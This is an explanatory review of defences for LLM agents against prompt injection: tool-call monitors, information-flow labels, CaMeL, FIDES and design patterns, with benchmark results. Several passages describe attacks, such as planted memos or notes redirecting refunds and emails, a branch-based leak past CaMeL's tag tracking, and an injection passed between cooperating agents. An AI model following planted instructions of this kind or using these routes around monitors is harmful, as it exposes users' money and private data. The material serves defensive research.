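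The example is the calendar agent that tells a colleague about a medical appointment. It has three tools: `list_events`, `update_event` and `send_email`. The developer first identifies the people the agent affects, here the user and everyone else invited to the user's events. The developer then lists what each of them values and turns each value into a possible loss. The user could lose privacy, and the other attendees, who value timely news, could get it late. Finally, the developer works out which behaviour of the agent could cause each loss, such as copying private details into an email, and decides which losses are important enough to prevent.

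This leads to two requirements. Notification emails should contain only essential event details, and no private information unless the user explicitly authorises it. Whenever the agent changes an event, it should promptly tell all the other attendees.

A monitor can't check either requirement because "essential", "private" and "promptly" have no exact meaning, so Doshi and colleagues rewrite both. The privacy requirement becomes a rule about data flow: all details of an event must be hidden from people who aren't attending it, anything derived from hidden data must be hidden from at least the same people, and no email may contain data that must be hidden from its recipient. The notification requirement becomes a rule about order, requiring one `send_email` to every attendee directly after each `update_event`.

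The data-flow rule replaces a judgement with a fact that software can look up. The monitor checks whether the colleague is on the medical appointment's list of attendees, not whether the appointment is embarrassing. He isn't on the list, so the agent can tell him the new time of the work meeting but not the reason for the change. The rule is cruder than the original requirement because it treats a dentist's appointment the same way. The monitor also has to track which data went into a message that a model composed, which is hard.

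The ordering rule has a different weakness, which it shares with *Soteria*'s rule about reading a file back. A monitor can block every other call until the emails have gone out, but it can't make the agent send them.

Each rule then goes into one or more of four tiers:

| Tier | What the software does | Calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Block | Always refuses | Private event data flowing into an email |
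| Require | Insists that a step follows | An email to each attendee after a change |
| Allow | Permits without asking | The first such email to each attendee |
| Confirm | Refers the decision to the user | Whether an email may include private information |

The developer chooses how strict to be. Blocking all emails once the agent has called `list_events` certainly stops leaks. But the agent has to see the events to find a conflict, so it could no longer notify anyone, which would break the ordering rule. The developer could also hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, or permit emails without confirmation only if they follow an approved template.

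These rules depend on labels. The Model Context Protocol offers only a few optional annotations and advises developers to treat tools as untrusted. The extension that Doshi and colleagues propose would require every tool to carry labels showing what it can do (read, write or execute, for instance), whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. A monitor could then stop any data labeled "private" from reaching a tool labeled "external write". If the label for whether a tool's data contains personal information was "unsure", the monitor could ask the user. A company can probably rely on the labels of tools it built itself, but for outside tools Doshi and colleagues suggest using trusted vendors or having someone certify the labels.

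### What the Alloy check proves

To test the design, Doshi and colleagues modelled it in Alloy, a language for describing systems in first-order relational logic. The model contains the tools, the messages between them, their labels and the steps of a run. The researchers defined each hazard as a condition on a trace. For example, `private_leak` is true if private data reaches a tool that shouldn't have it.

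Alloy's analyser then searches for a trace that meets the rules and still contains a hazard. It found none, though without the rules it quickly found a trace in which private data ended up in an external email. With the rules, it still found safe traces in which the agent created an event, moved it and notified the participants. This matters because rules that forbid everything would also have prevented the hazard.

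The search is exhaustive but bounded. If *k* is the greatest number of steps that the analyser considers, the result is:

for every trace τ in the model with at most *k* steps, if τ obeys the rules, then τ contains no hazard.

This is stronger than testing, because the analyser covers every combination of events within the bound, including ones nobody thought of. It is weaker than a proof by induction, which covers traces of any length, because the analyser could miss a leak that takes *k* + 1 steps. People who use Alloy accept this limit because, as a rule of thumb, most design errors show up in small examples.

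The Alloy result also applies only to a model of an agent. Doshi and colleagues left building the software that would intercept real tool calls to future work, so they did not measure how often a working calendar agent would finish its task under these rules, how many questions it would ask the user, or how long a developer would need to write the labels. The result also would not reveal anything the real `send_email` might do that the model left out, such as attaching the full event automatically.

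### How much there is to write

For an agent with *T* tools, the number of rules about single calls grows roughly in proportion to *T*. Rules about one tool followed by another could concern any ordered pair, including a tool followed by itself, so there are *T*² pairs to consider. The calendar agent has 3 tools and so 9 pairs. An agent with 30 tools has 900 pairs, and one more tool adds 61. Most pairs are harmless and need no rule, but someone has to find the ones that do. If the rules also have to differ from task to task, someone has to repeat this work for every request.

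Labels can reduce this work considerably. A single rule that keeps private data away from tools that write to the outside world covers every such pair of tools, and a new tool needs only its own labels. The work then grows roughly in proportion to the number of tools, as long as the labels are detailed enough to distinguish harmful pairs from useful ones.

A good rule can also cover many situations. Wang, Poskitt and Sun wrote 12 rules for a household robot and tested them on 250 hazardous tasks. One rule, which lets the robot pour liquid only onto things on an approved list, prevented 96 of these tasks. Together, the rules cut hazardous outcomes to zero in all ten categories, while the share of safe tasks completed fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks they were testing, which a developer with a new agent doesn't have.

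STPA can produce a list of requirements, though it may be longer than anyone wants to read. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) ran an automated version on an agent that handles medical records through eight tools, and it generated 5,138 candidate requirements. To keep their study manageable, the researchers drew a random 4%, had a model merge them, and sampled again, which left 38 distinct rules. They then added 50 that a model had written directly. A hospital could hardly discard most of the requirements at random, so someone would have to go through them.

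Hong and colleagues, who include three of the people behind the calendar agent, combined this medical policy with the written policies of two benchmarks, one for an airline's customer-service agent and one for a voice assistant in a car. They judged that ordinary software could enforce 93 (74%) of the 126 requirements on the agents' behaviour. Only five of the 93 needed rules about order or data flow. The others needed simpler measures, most often a check on a tool's arguments, such as whether the customer cancelling a ticket owns it. Some of these measures are confirmation prompts, which still require the user's approval.

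The remaining 33 requirements concerned matters like tone, made-up information and common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that software could enforce a cruder version, in which the customer has to reply with exactly the word "compensation", though an airline might not want that.

They then ran the agents with and without a monitor for the enforceable rules:

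| Agent and model | Runs that broke a rule, no monitor | Tasks solved, no monitor | Tasks solved, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the monitor, no run can break one of these rules, by construction. More surprisingly, the agents solved at least as many tasks with it, although only the gains for the car assistant and the medical agent are statistically reliable. Hong and colleagues suggest that a refusal with a clear reason leads the agent to look for an acceptable action instead of finishing with a wrong one. In *The Verifier Tax*, by contrast, blocked agents often ran out of turns. When simulated users tried to manipulate the medical agent, 62% of runs without the monitor broke a rule. Newer models would probably break fewer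 rules than GPT-5 did, but they still wouldn't guarantee that no rule is broken.

Writing these simple checks took more work than the rule count suggests. The original `cancel_ticket` tool takes only a ticket number, so a monitor can't tell from the call who is asking. The researchers had to add arguments to 6 of the 16 airline tools and 6 of the 8 medical ones. The agent fills in these arguments itself, so the ownership check stops an impostor only if something else ties the customer's identity to the login. The researchers also considered 34 medical requirements enforceable but left ten of them unimplemented because those needed a medical expert, for example to list suitable dosage units for each drug.

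### Changes and mistakes

Rules also need to be reviewed whenever the tools change. Suppose a bank adds a `schedule_payment` tool to an agent whose rules mention only `send_money`. AgentSpec and Invariant's analyser allow any call that no rule blocks, so the agent can now pay anyone by scheduling the payment. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows, so the new tool is useless until someone writes a rule for it. Users will soon complain about a tool that doesn't work, but an unguarded tool may go unnoticed until money has gone missing.

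These studies count rules but don't measure how long people take to write them or how often they make mistakes. One of the studies, by Balunović and colleagues, does contain an example of a mistake. Its rule is meant to stop an agent from sending an email after reading a document with personal information, unless the recipient owns the document. As printed, the rule raises its error when the owner and the recipient are the same person, so it would block emails to the owner and allow emails to anyone else. The rule is only an illustration in a short workshop paper, but a monitor would enforce it as strictly as the correct version.

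*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly points out that Progent's guarantee depends heavily on manual rules being correct and complete. Progent comes with a type checker and a tool that finds overlapping conditions. These can catch a badly formed policy, but not a well-formed rule that does the opposite of what its writer intended.

Handwritten rules can work very well when people get them right. On ASB, a benchmark of attacks on ten kinds of agent, attacks succeeded 70.3% of the time without a defence. Shi and colleagues report that manual rules provably reduced this to zero. But those rules relied on extra human insight. Some of the attackers' tools had names and descriptions so similar to the real ones that, according to the researchers, even a person would struggle to tell them apart without knowing in advance which to trust.

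### Why narrow agents are easier

Fixed rules handle the refund request badly. A fixed rule for a general banking assistant either allows `send_money` in every task, which leaves the outsider's attack possible, or forbids it, which also stops the refund. A $100 limit still lets the outsider take up to $100. A list of approved payees blocks payments to the outsider, but probably also to the person who is due the refund. AgentSpec's family rule would require the user to approve nearly every refund, and the user may well approve the wrong one.

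Shi and colleagues describe the same dilemma with `send_email`. An agent needs this tool to send Alice an update but not to summarise unread messages, where an attacker may have planted instructions. They address this by having a language model write a new policy for each task.

Now suppose the agent does nothing except refunds. Let *R*(*a*) be the total that the user received from account *a* over the past month, and *S*(*a*) the total that the agent has already sent back. A fixed rule can then allow a payment of amount *m* to account *a* only if

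*S*(*a*) + *m* ≤ *R*(*a*).

Under this rule, the outsider who made a tiny payment can get back at most that payment. The agent might still refund the wrong person, but for no more than that person had sent. Whoever writes the rule doesn't need to know which refund the user will ask for. The same rule would stop a general assistant from paying the user's rent, because the landlord has never sent the user money.

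This is why Doshi and colleagues recommend narrow agents for work that needs guarantees. When an agent has a few tools and one purpose, people can list what it should never do, and the list stays valid from one request to the next. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a review of 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. Only five, all for specialised agents, had checkable rules that applied across all of an agent's tasks. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents did. This suggests that few people have managed to write such rules for a general-purpose agent, though it doesn't prove that nobody could, because benchmarks reflect what researchers choose to study.

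A narrow focus doesn't guarantee that such rules exist, since 20 of the 25 benchmarks for specialised agents also lacked them. Hong and colleagues had hoped to infer the missing rules from how each benchmark scored its tasks, but gave up because the tasks often conflicted. In one benchmark for sales agents, the correct response to a question about whether a potential customer was "qualified" was to refuse on privacy grounds, but the correct response to a nearly identical question was to answer it. No single rule fits both tasks, so the benchmark's designers would first have to decide how agents should handle such questions.

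Even the refund rule works only if labels separate the bank's own records from the memos that senders write.

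## Tracking where data came from and where it may go

Information-flow control attaches such labels to data, carries them through each computation and checks them before data or decisions reach a tool. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976, and engineers have since applied it to smartphones and web browsers. The method suits agents because its rules refer to labels instead of tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) covers 27 tools in all four AgentDojo settings with three policies that stay the same from one request to the next.

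### Labels and how they combine

The simplest labels record integrity, meaning whether the data's source is trusted. The two labels are T (trusted) and U (untrusted), ordered T ⊑ U, where ⊑ means "may flow to". Trusted data may go anywhere that accepts untrusted data, but untrusted data may not go where a tool requires trusted data.

When software derives new data from old, the result's label is the join (⊔) of its inputs' labels, which is the least restrictive label that all the inputs may flow to. So T ⊔ T = T, but T ⊔ U = U, and a summary of nine trusted documents and one untrusted one is untrusted. A set of labels with such an order and joins is called a lattice (strictly, a join-semilattice).

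Confidentiality labels follow the same rule. Here the label is the set of people who may read the data, and the join is the intersection of the sets, because someone who reads a summary learns something about every document behind it. If *i* is the integrity label and *R* the set of readers, the full rule is:

(*i*₁, *R*₁) ⊔ (*i*₂, *R*₂) = (*i*₁ ⊔ *i*₂, *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂).

Suppose 12 people at a company may read a project plan and 5 may read a salary spreadsheet, with 3 people on both lists. If an agent uses both documents to write a budget note, only those 3 people may read the note. Adding an exchange rate from a public website doesn't change who may read the note, because everyone may read the website. But the note becomes untrusted, because a stranger could have written the website's content.

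### Two rules for every tool

Costa and colleagues build their policies from two rules. The trusted-action rule allows consequential calls, such as payments, deletions and bookings, only if the model decided in a trusted context to make the call and every argument that needs to be trusted has the label T. The permitted-flow rule allows the agent to send data out only if every recipient in *Q* is among the data's permitted readers *R* (*Q* ⊆ *R*). The agent may therefore email the budget note to any of the 3 people on both lists, but not to a fourth who may read only the plan.

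The permitted-flow rule limits the damage from prompt injection but does not prevent it. An attacker might still trick the agent into sending an email, but only to people who were already allowed to read its contents.

Sometimes the user wants to share data with someone outside its label. For tools that send data out, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore permits a call that satisfies either the permitted-flow rule or the trusted-action rule. If the user asks the agent to send their manager a summary of emails that the manager never received, the call fails the permitted-flow rule. The trusted-action rule still allows it if the decision to send came from the user's request and not from anything in the emails. Security researchers call this robust declassification, because an attacker's text can't cause the release.

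### One untrusted read taints everything after it

The join rule works badly when a language model does the computing. In an ordinary program, software can track which variables go into a sum. A model reads its whole context, and any part of it might influence any word of the output. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls tracking labels through language models an open problem. For now, the only safe assumption is that the output carries the labels of everything the model read.

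If the messages in the context have labels ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, the context has the label ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ. Adding a message can make this label more restrictive but never less. After the agent has read one untrusted email, its context is tainted, and every later decision counts as untrusted until the context is cleared.

In the earlier example of the summary for the manager, the agent reads the emails, one of which might come from an attacker, and then asks to send the summary. The monitor has to block the call, even if every email is harmless, because the decision now comes from a tainted context. This has much the same effect as the rule against running code after reading any email, except that it applies to every consequential tool.

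### A planner that never sees the data

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the dual LLM pattern, a defence against prompt injection that Willison first proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and can call tools. It never receives untrusted data, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's output in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. For example, the privileged model can instruct the software to send `$email-summary-1` to the manager without reading the summary.

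The planner's context stays trusted, so the agent can send the email. An attacker's text can still cause the quarantined model to write a false summary, but it can't make the planner call another tool.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner correctly decides to look up the address and send the document. But the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes, so an attacker who can edit the notes can replace Bob's address with their own. The agent then makes the calls the user wanted but sends the document to the attacker.

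The researchers' own system, CaMeL (2025), closes the gap by adding labels to the two-model design. The privileged model first turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the refund, the program might be:

```
payments = list_transactions()
refund = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Who sent the user money last week, and how much?",
    payments, output_schema=Payment)
send_money(recipient=refund.account, amount=refund.amount)
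```

A custom interpreter then runs the program line by line. It calls `list_transactions`, stores the result in `payments`, and tags it with its source and permitted readers. Next it passes the payments to the quarantined model, which must return an account and an amount in a fixed format. The variable `refund` inherits the tags of `payments`. Before the interpreter calls `send_money`, it runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call based on its arguments and their tags. If the policy denies the call, the software can ask the user.

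FIDES, from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, combines labels and hidden data differently. Its planner works in the usual agent loop, choosing one call at a time instead of writing a whole program at the start. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares each field's label with that of the planner's context. It shows the planner any field that wouldn't make the context's label more restrictive and replaces the others with variables. In a list of transactions, the planner might see the dates and amounts but only variable names in place of the memos.

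The planner can pass a variable to a tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. The answer becomes another variable, whose label is the join of the context's label and the labels of all variables used in the query. The planner can also open a variable and read it, which CaMeL's planner can't do, but the context then takes on the variable's label. If the variable is untrusted, the monitor will block later consequential calls or refer them to the user.

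This lets FIDES handle some data-dependent tasks. For example, an agent that must read a to-do list to learn what to look up can read it and continue, as long as the remaining steps aren't consequential. It couldn't go on to pay a bill on the list.

Costa and colleagues suggest a partial solution: restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no. Suppose the user wants a calendar entry if any recent email asks for a meeting. The planner reads only one yes-or-no answer, so an attacker can influence its next decision by at most one bit. If the quarantined model could choose from eight options, the limit would be three bits. A policy could treat such small answers as safe enough for consequential tool calls.

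One bit is too little to carry a planted instruction, but it can still determine whether an action happens. Anyone who emails the user asking for a meeting can trigger the calendar entry. In the researchers' example, the quarantined model also takes the time and participants from the email, so the sender can choose those too.

### What the two systems prove

CaMeL's main guarantee concerns control flow, the choice and order of tool calls. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) states it as a requirement that the run stay within a plan set by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the run takes, but it can't add new ones.

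How much protection this gives depends on the plan. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL without its policy checks. One of the benchmark's banking tasks was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, which carried out whatever the file requested. An attack through the file succeeded twice without adding anything to the plan, which already allowed any tool call.

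Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL has no theorem showing that it correctly tracks the tags on data passing through the plan, and they found leaks. If a program sends an email only when an account balance is high, CaMeL blocks the email, because a step inside a branch takes on the tag of the data that decided the branch. (*SPA* (2026) applies the same rule when it checks a plan before running it.) A program can get round this rule by assigning a new value to a public variable only when the balance is low. CaMeL makes the variable's tag more restrictive only if the assignment runs. When the balance is high, the variable stays public, and its unchanged value reveals that the balance is high.

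CaMeL's planner doesn't read untrusted data, so an attacker would need another way to make it write such a program, perhaps by getting the user to paste in text. But a guarantee meant to hold for any model must also hold when the model writes a malicious program.

FIDES has a theorem that guarantees a property called explicit secrecy, which means that the steps the agent took don't copy secrets to public places. More precisely, let *g* be the combined effect of those steps on stored data. If two possible states of the data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, differ only in their secrets, then *g*(*d*₁) and *g*(*d*₂) agree on everything public.

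The theorem takes the steps as given, so it doesn't cover what the choice of steps reveals. If an agent emails a colleague only when a medical test is positive, the colleague can infer the result even if the email doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues chose this weaker property deliberately, because ruling out such leaks would mean forbidding almost every public action after the agent had read anything private. Their proof also assumes that the model always gives the same output for the same input.

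Garby and colleagues prove a stronger result, called noninterference, for a small programming language they designed for agents. Changing the secrets in a program's input does not change the probabilities of what an outsider sees, except possibly through whether the program finishes. The theorem also covers programs that get new code from a model and run it. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof, which applies to the same interpreter that calls the model. Developers still have to label data sources correctly and put checks on sensitive tools.

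None of these guarantees automatically extends to a group of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three CaMeL agents: a coordinator, one that queried a database and one that sent messages. The user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, and the database contained a planted instruction. The coordinator treated the database results as untrusted and never showed them to its planner. But it included the summary in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as instructions from its user. The messaging agent's planner read the planted text and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

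This attack seems to be rare in practice. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent. A new protocol that sends instructions and data between agents separately reduced the rate to 0.0%. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran these tests without data policies, so the figures measure only how well control flow was protected.

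### How many tasks the agents finish

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo in May 2025, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. The table shows the share of tasks completed with no attack present. "Labels only" means an ordinary agent whose planner reads everything and whose calls go through the policy checks:

| Model and defence | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, none | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
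| GPT-4o, labels only | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, none | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, labels only | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, FIDES | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

Across the four settings, o1 completed an average of 84% of tasks without a defence, 44% with labels only and 61% with FIDES. Hiding the data therefore recovers less than half of the task completion lost to the policy checks. Travel is an exception, because many of its tasks need only tools that the policies allow in a tainted context.

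The loss has two causes. The first is planner error, which better models reduce. Planners sometimes confuse variable names or forget to use the quarantined model. With the policy checks switched off, FIDES completed 24 percentage points fewer tasks than the ordinary agent with GPT-4o, but only about 6 points fewer with o1. The second cause is that the policies forbid what some tasks require, and better models don't help with this. Turning the checks on lowered FIDES's completion rate with o1 by another 17 percentage points. The researchers classify about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks as data-dependent, compared with 5% in the office workspace and 10% in travel.

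Newer tests show the same pattern. Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also built FIDES, ran it with o3-mini and counted only tasks that needed no human approval. FIDES completed 50.1% of them and labels alone 35.5%. (Their own agent, Prudentia, did better by telling the planner about the policies.)

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With GPT-5.2, it completed 32 of 48 runs without policy checks and 18 with them. With Xiaomi's MiMo-v2.5, it completed 34 without them and 18 with them. Sixteen tasks are too few for precise estimates, and the 95% confidence interval for the completion rate with checks extends about 27 percentage points either way, but the drop is large with both models. On the Slack tasks, other researchers found that CaMeL completed 7 of 21 with its policies on, and that a different system completed 15 without its policies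 and 8 with them. They said that many of the tasks need data flows that no secure policy would allow.

Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on the ordinary GPT-4o agent, 21 on FIDES without policy checks, and none on either with the checks on. Under AgentDojo's own scoring, three attacks succeeded against the full version of FIDES. The researchers discounted these because they didn't count an attack if AgentDojo had scored a blocked call as a success, if the policies allow the action, or if the attacker only changed some text, for example by inserting praise for a hotel. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, though attackers may still have had some influence. The attacks were also fixed in advance and didn't adapt to the defence.

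Garby and colleagues found that in 97 of the 144 pairs of a banking task and an attack, the attack needs a tool or file that would never appear in a plan for the user's task. Planning before reading the data is generally enough to stop these attacks, so only the other 47 pairs test the labels. A high overall security score on these tasks is therefore weak evidence that the labels work.

### The refund with labels

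In the CaMeL program for the refund, the planner decides to call `send_money` before anyone has read the transaction list, so the decision is trusted. The recipient and amount come from the list, which contains a memo that the outsider wrote. What happens next depends on the policy and on how finely someone has labelled the list:

| What the monitor requires | Genuine refund | Payment redirected by the memo |
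|---|---|---|
| A trusted decision | Goes through | Goes through |
| A trusted decision and trusted arguments, with the whole list untrusted | Blocked, or the user decides | Blocked, or the user decides |
| The same, but with the bank's own fields trusted | Goes through if ordinary code selects the payment | Can't happen |

For `send_money`, Costa and colleagues tested the policy in the top row. It ignores the arguments' labels, so a memo that corrupted the quarantined model's answer could redirect the refund without breaking the policy. They don't report this happening, but the attack they used was designed to make an agent call new tools, not to corrupt that answer.

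*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL with checks on the plan before it runs, and also uses the stricter rule in the middle row. Its policy forbids any `send_money` call with an untrusted recipient or amount. This stops both the theft and the refund, because both take their details from the same untrusted list. The monitor can refer the payment to the user, who then has to work out whether the account belongs to the right person.

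Finer labels help in this case. If the bank vouches for dates, amounts and account numbers, the program can pick out last week's payment by its date without a model reading any memos, so the outsider's instruction has no effect. But if the outsider's payment arrived in the same week, the date alone doesn't identify which payment the user meant. The label T means that the bank recorded the payment accurately, not that the user wants to refund it. If the user had asked to refund "the person who paid for the concert ticket", only the memos could identify the payment, and the monitor would have to block the refund or ask the user.

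A program can also endorse data, which means deciding with proper authority to treat untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues' agent lets the planner do this itself, before it has seen any data. For example, the planner can declare that it will trust the contents of a bill the user has asked it to pay. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with its checks on, twice as many as CaMeL. With Qwen3.7-plus, it completed 36 with endorsement and 30 without.

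Only 2 of 1,296 attacks on the agent succeeded. In both, the user asked the agent to make the payment described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with their own payment request. A real bill and a forged one in the same file get the same label, so without endorsement the monitor would block both.

### Estimating which inputs mattered

A model's output often depends on only part of its context, and much of the trouble comes from assuming that it depends on all of it. If an agent reads a lunch invitation and then pays the rent as the user asked, the invitation probably didn't affect the payment. Several groups have tried to identify which inputs influenced an output, so that the output takes on only those inputs' labels.

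Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) that looks for a subset of the messages sufficient to produce a similar response. The model then regenerates the response from that subset alone. The new response can't have copied anything from the messages left out, so it doesn't need their labels. This keeps most of the guarantee, but an attacker might still influence which messages the method keeps. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI (2026)* adds that running the model several times makes such methods slow.

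Other methods estimate influence without running the model again on less data. RTBAS, which Costa and colleagues also describe, uses either the model's attention (its internal weighting of parts of the input) or a second model as a judge. *GIF* (2026) makes small changes to the numbers that represent each part of the input and measures how much the probabilities of the possible outputs shift. If changing a part barely shifts these probabilities, that part carries little information into the output. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), Agent-Sentry tracks whether untrusted sources influenced the sensitive arguments of a tool call.

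*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES with its own tracker, NeuroTaint, which gives some idea of what such estimates gain and lose. In 140 scenarios where untrusted data did not influence the action, FIDES raised a false alarm in 94 and NeuroTaint in 1. In 40 others, untrusted data influenced which action the agent took. FIDES missed 23 of these and NeuroTaint missed 3. The FIDES result fits its design, which does not track what the choice of steps reveals. NeuroTaint's developers ran this comparison, and the attacks were not tailored to NeuroTaint.

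An estimator like this would make an agent far more useful, but it would become part of the trusted computing base, and an attacker could keep trying until the estimator makes a mistake.

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) limits the model's role more tightly. Its system, FlowSeal, labels private records by owner and intercepts every attempt to write or share something. Ordinary software decides when a check is necessary. A separate model, isolated from the conversation, then compares the outgoing text with the protected records, because a paraphrase can reveal a secret without copying any of its words. Across the tests, between 0% and 3.3% of private items leaked, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. The researchers prove a confidentiality property for the system, but they can only measure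 how often the model recognises a paraphrase.

### The work of labelling

As with the calendar agent, labels move most of the human work from individual tasks to tools. For each field a tool returns, someone has to know where the data comes from and decide who may read it and who could have written it.

AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues added them with wrapper functions around its tools. They assumed that only an email's sender and recipients may read it, though they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. For integrity, they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. This makes the test clean, but a developer doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. If someone mistakenly marks one of those fields as trusted, the planner reads the attacker's text with full permission to act.

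Marking everything as untrusted is safer but blocks more tool calls. *APPA* (2026) instead labels the results of unlabelled tools "unknown", so developers can add labels gradually. A system could also upgrade a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier finds no planted instructions in it. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that relying on such classifiers can weaken the guarantee.

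CaMeL also depends on users to "codify and specify security policies and maintain them", as its researchers acknowledge in a passage Willison quotes. Willison writes that this makes him deeply nervous because he has trouble thinking through such policies himself, even after two decades of working on application security. Sensible defaults would help, and the two general rules are a good start, but someone still has to decide whether `send_money` should check its arguments. That decision determines whether the outsider can redirect the refund.

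### Can a general-purpose agent have guarantees?

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer meaningful and reliable safety guarantees as long as agents and their defences rely on the current class of language models. They expect better models and better attack detection to remain heuristic and therefore brittle. They recommend instead that developers deliberately limit what agents can do, so that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input cannot trigger a consequential action.

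The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees:

| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading any data | Change what goes into the calls, such as the body of an email |
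| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no | Make the model misjudge that document |
| Dual LLM | A planner handles variables that a quarantined model fills in | Change the value of a variable |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a whole program, as in CaMeL | Change the values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | If it is in the prompt, affect the initial query but not the reply |

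These patterns limit attackers' influence, but most don't eliminate it. For example, an agent looking for invoices could use map-reduce and have a separate model judge each file. An attacker could still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, as they could by putting a fake invoice in the folder, but they could not make the agent email them the user's other files.

The argument against general-purpose agents is an unproven prediction, and later work makes it look too strong in one respect. The noninterference proof by Garby and colleagues covers every program in their language, including programs that a model writes for tasks nobody anticipated, so a guarantee doesn't require a narrow purpose. However, the proof doesn't make every task possible under the rules. When untrusted data has to determine a consequential action, the monitor must block the action, or someone must endorse the data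 or approve the call.

How much this matters depends on the job. An office assistant that mostly finds, summarises and forwards information rarely has to act on what strangers write, and with o1, FIDES lowered its score by less than 6 percentage points. A banking assistant has to pay bills and refunds using details that other people supply, and its score fell by 40 percentage points.

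## Planning that needs fewer approvals

In those tests, a blocked call usually meant a failed task. The software could ask the user to approve the call, which would raise the scores but require more approvals. Instead, the agent can plan a sequence of calls that the monitor will allow, or ask the user once about a piece of data rather than many times about actions. It can also read untrusted text in a separate context to keep that text out of its main one. Sometimes a call is blocked only because an earlier step, such as a log entry, is missing, and the agent can go back and complete it.

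### Counting approvals

Kolluri and colleagues propose two measures of how much an agent relies on its user. An intervention is one question the user has to answer. Let *v*(τ) be the number of interventions in a trace τ, and suppose the agent attempts *n* tasks, producing the traces τ₁ to τₙ. The human-in-the-loop load is the total for the tasks it completes:

load = Σ *v*(τᵢ), summed over completed tasks *i*.

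The task completion rate with at most *k* interventions, written TCR@*k*, is:

TCR@*k* = (number of completed tasks *i* with *v*(τᵢ) ≤ *k*) / *n*.

Suppose an agent attempts four tasks. It completes three, with 0, 2 and 5 interventions, and fails the fourth after 9. Its load is 7. Its TCR@0 is 25%, its TCR@2 is 50%, and its TCR with unlimited interventions is 75%.

The 9 questions in the failed task don't count toward the load. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting calls that the policy didn't allow, and the researchers reason that a user would notice the lack of progress and stop it. But the user would have to answer some of those questions before giving up, so the load understates the burden. An agent can also lower its load by completing fewer tasks.

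Earlier tests of FIDES and CaMeL compared a defended agent that could not ask for approval (TCR@0) with an undefended one that never had to ask. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this is unfair, because an undefended agent doing serious work would need approval for every consequential action. They ran such an agent on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, and it completed 62.5% of tasks with unlimited approvals but only 24.3% without any. Adding labels and policy checks raised completion without approvals to 35.5% and cut the load from 48.2 to 32.4, because the monitor could use the labels to identify safe calls and let them through. The agent still completed 62.5% of tasks with unlimited approvals.

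The argument depends on how people use undefended agents. Many Claude Code users have switched approvals off or let a classifier decide, so for them the alternative to FIDES is an agent that rarely asks for approval. FIDES completes fewer tasks than that agent, but it gives a guarantee that the agent lacks.

### Telling the planner about the rules

The planner in FIDES isn't given the policies that the monitor enforces. It may open a variable it doesn't need and taint its context, so that the monitor then blocks a payment. Prudentia, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, gives the planner this information. Each tool's description states whether the tool needs a trusted context, and the instructions explain what taints the context and tell the planner to minimize interventions.

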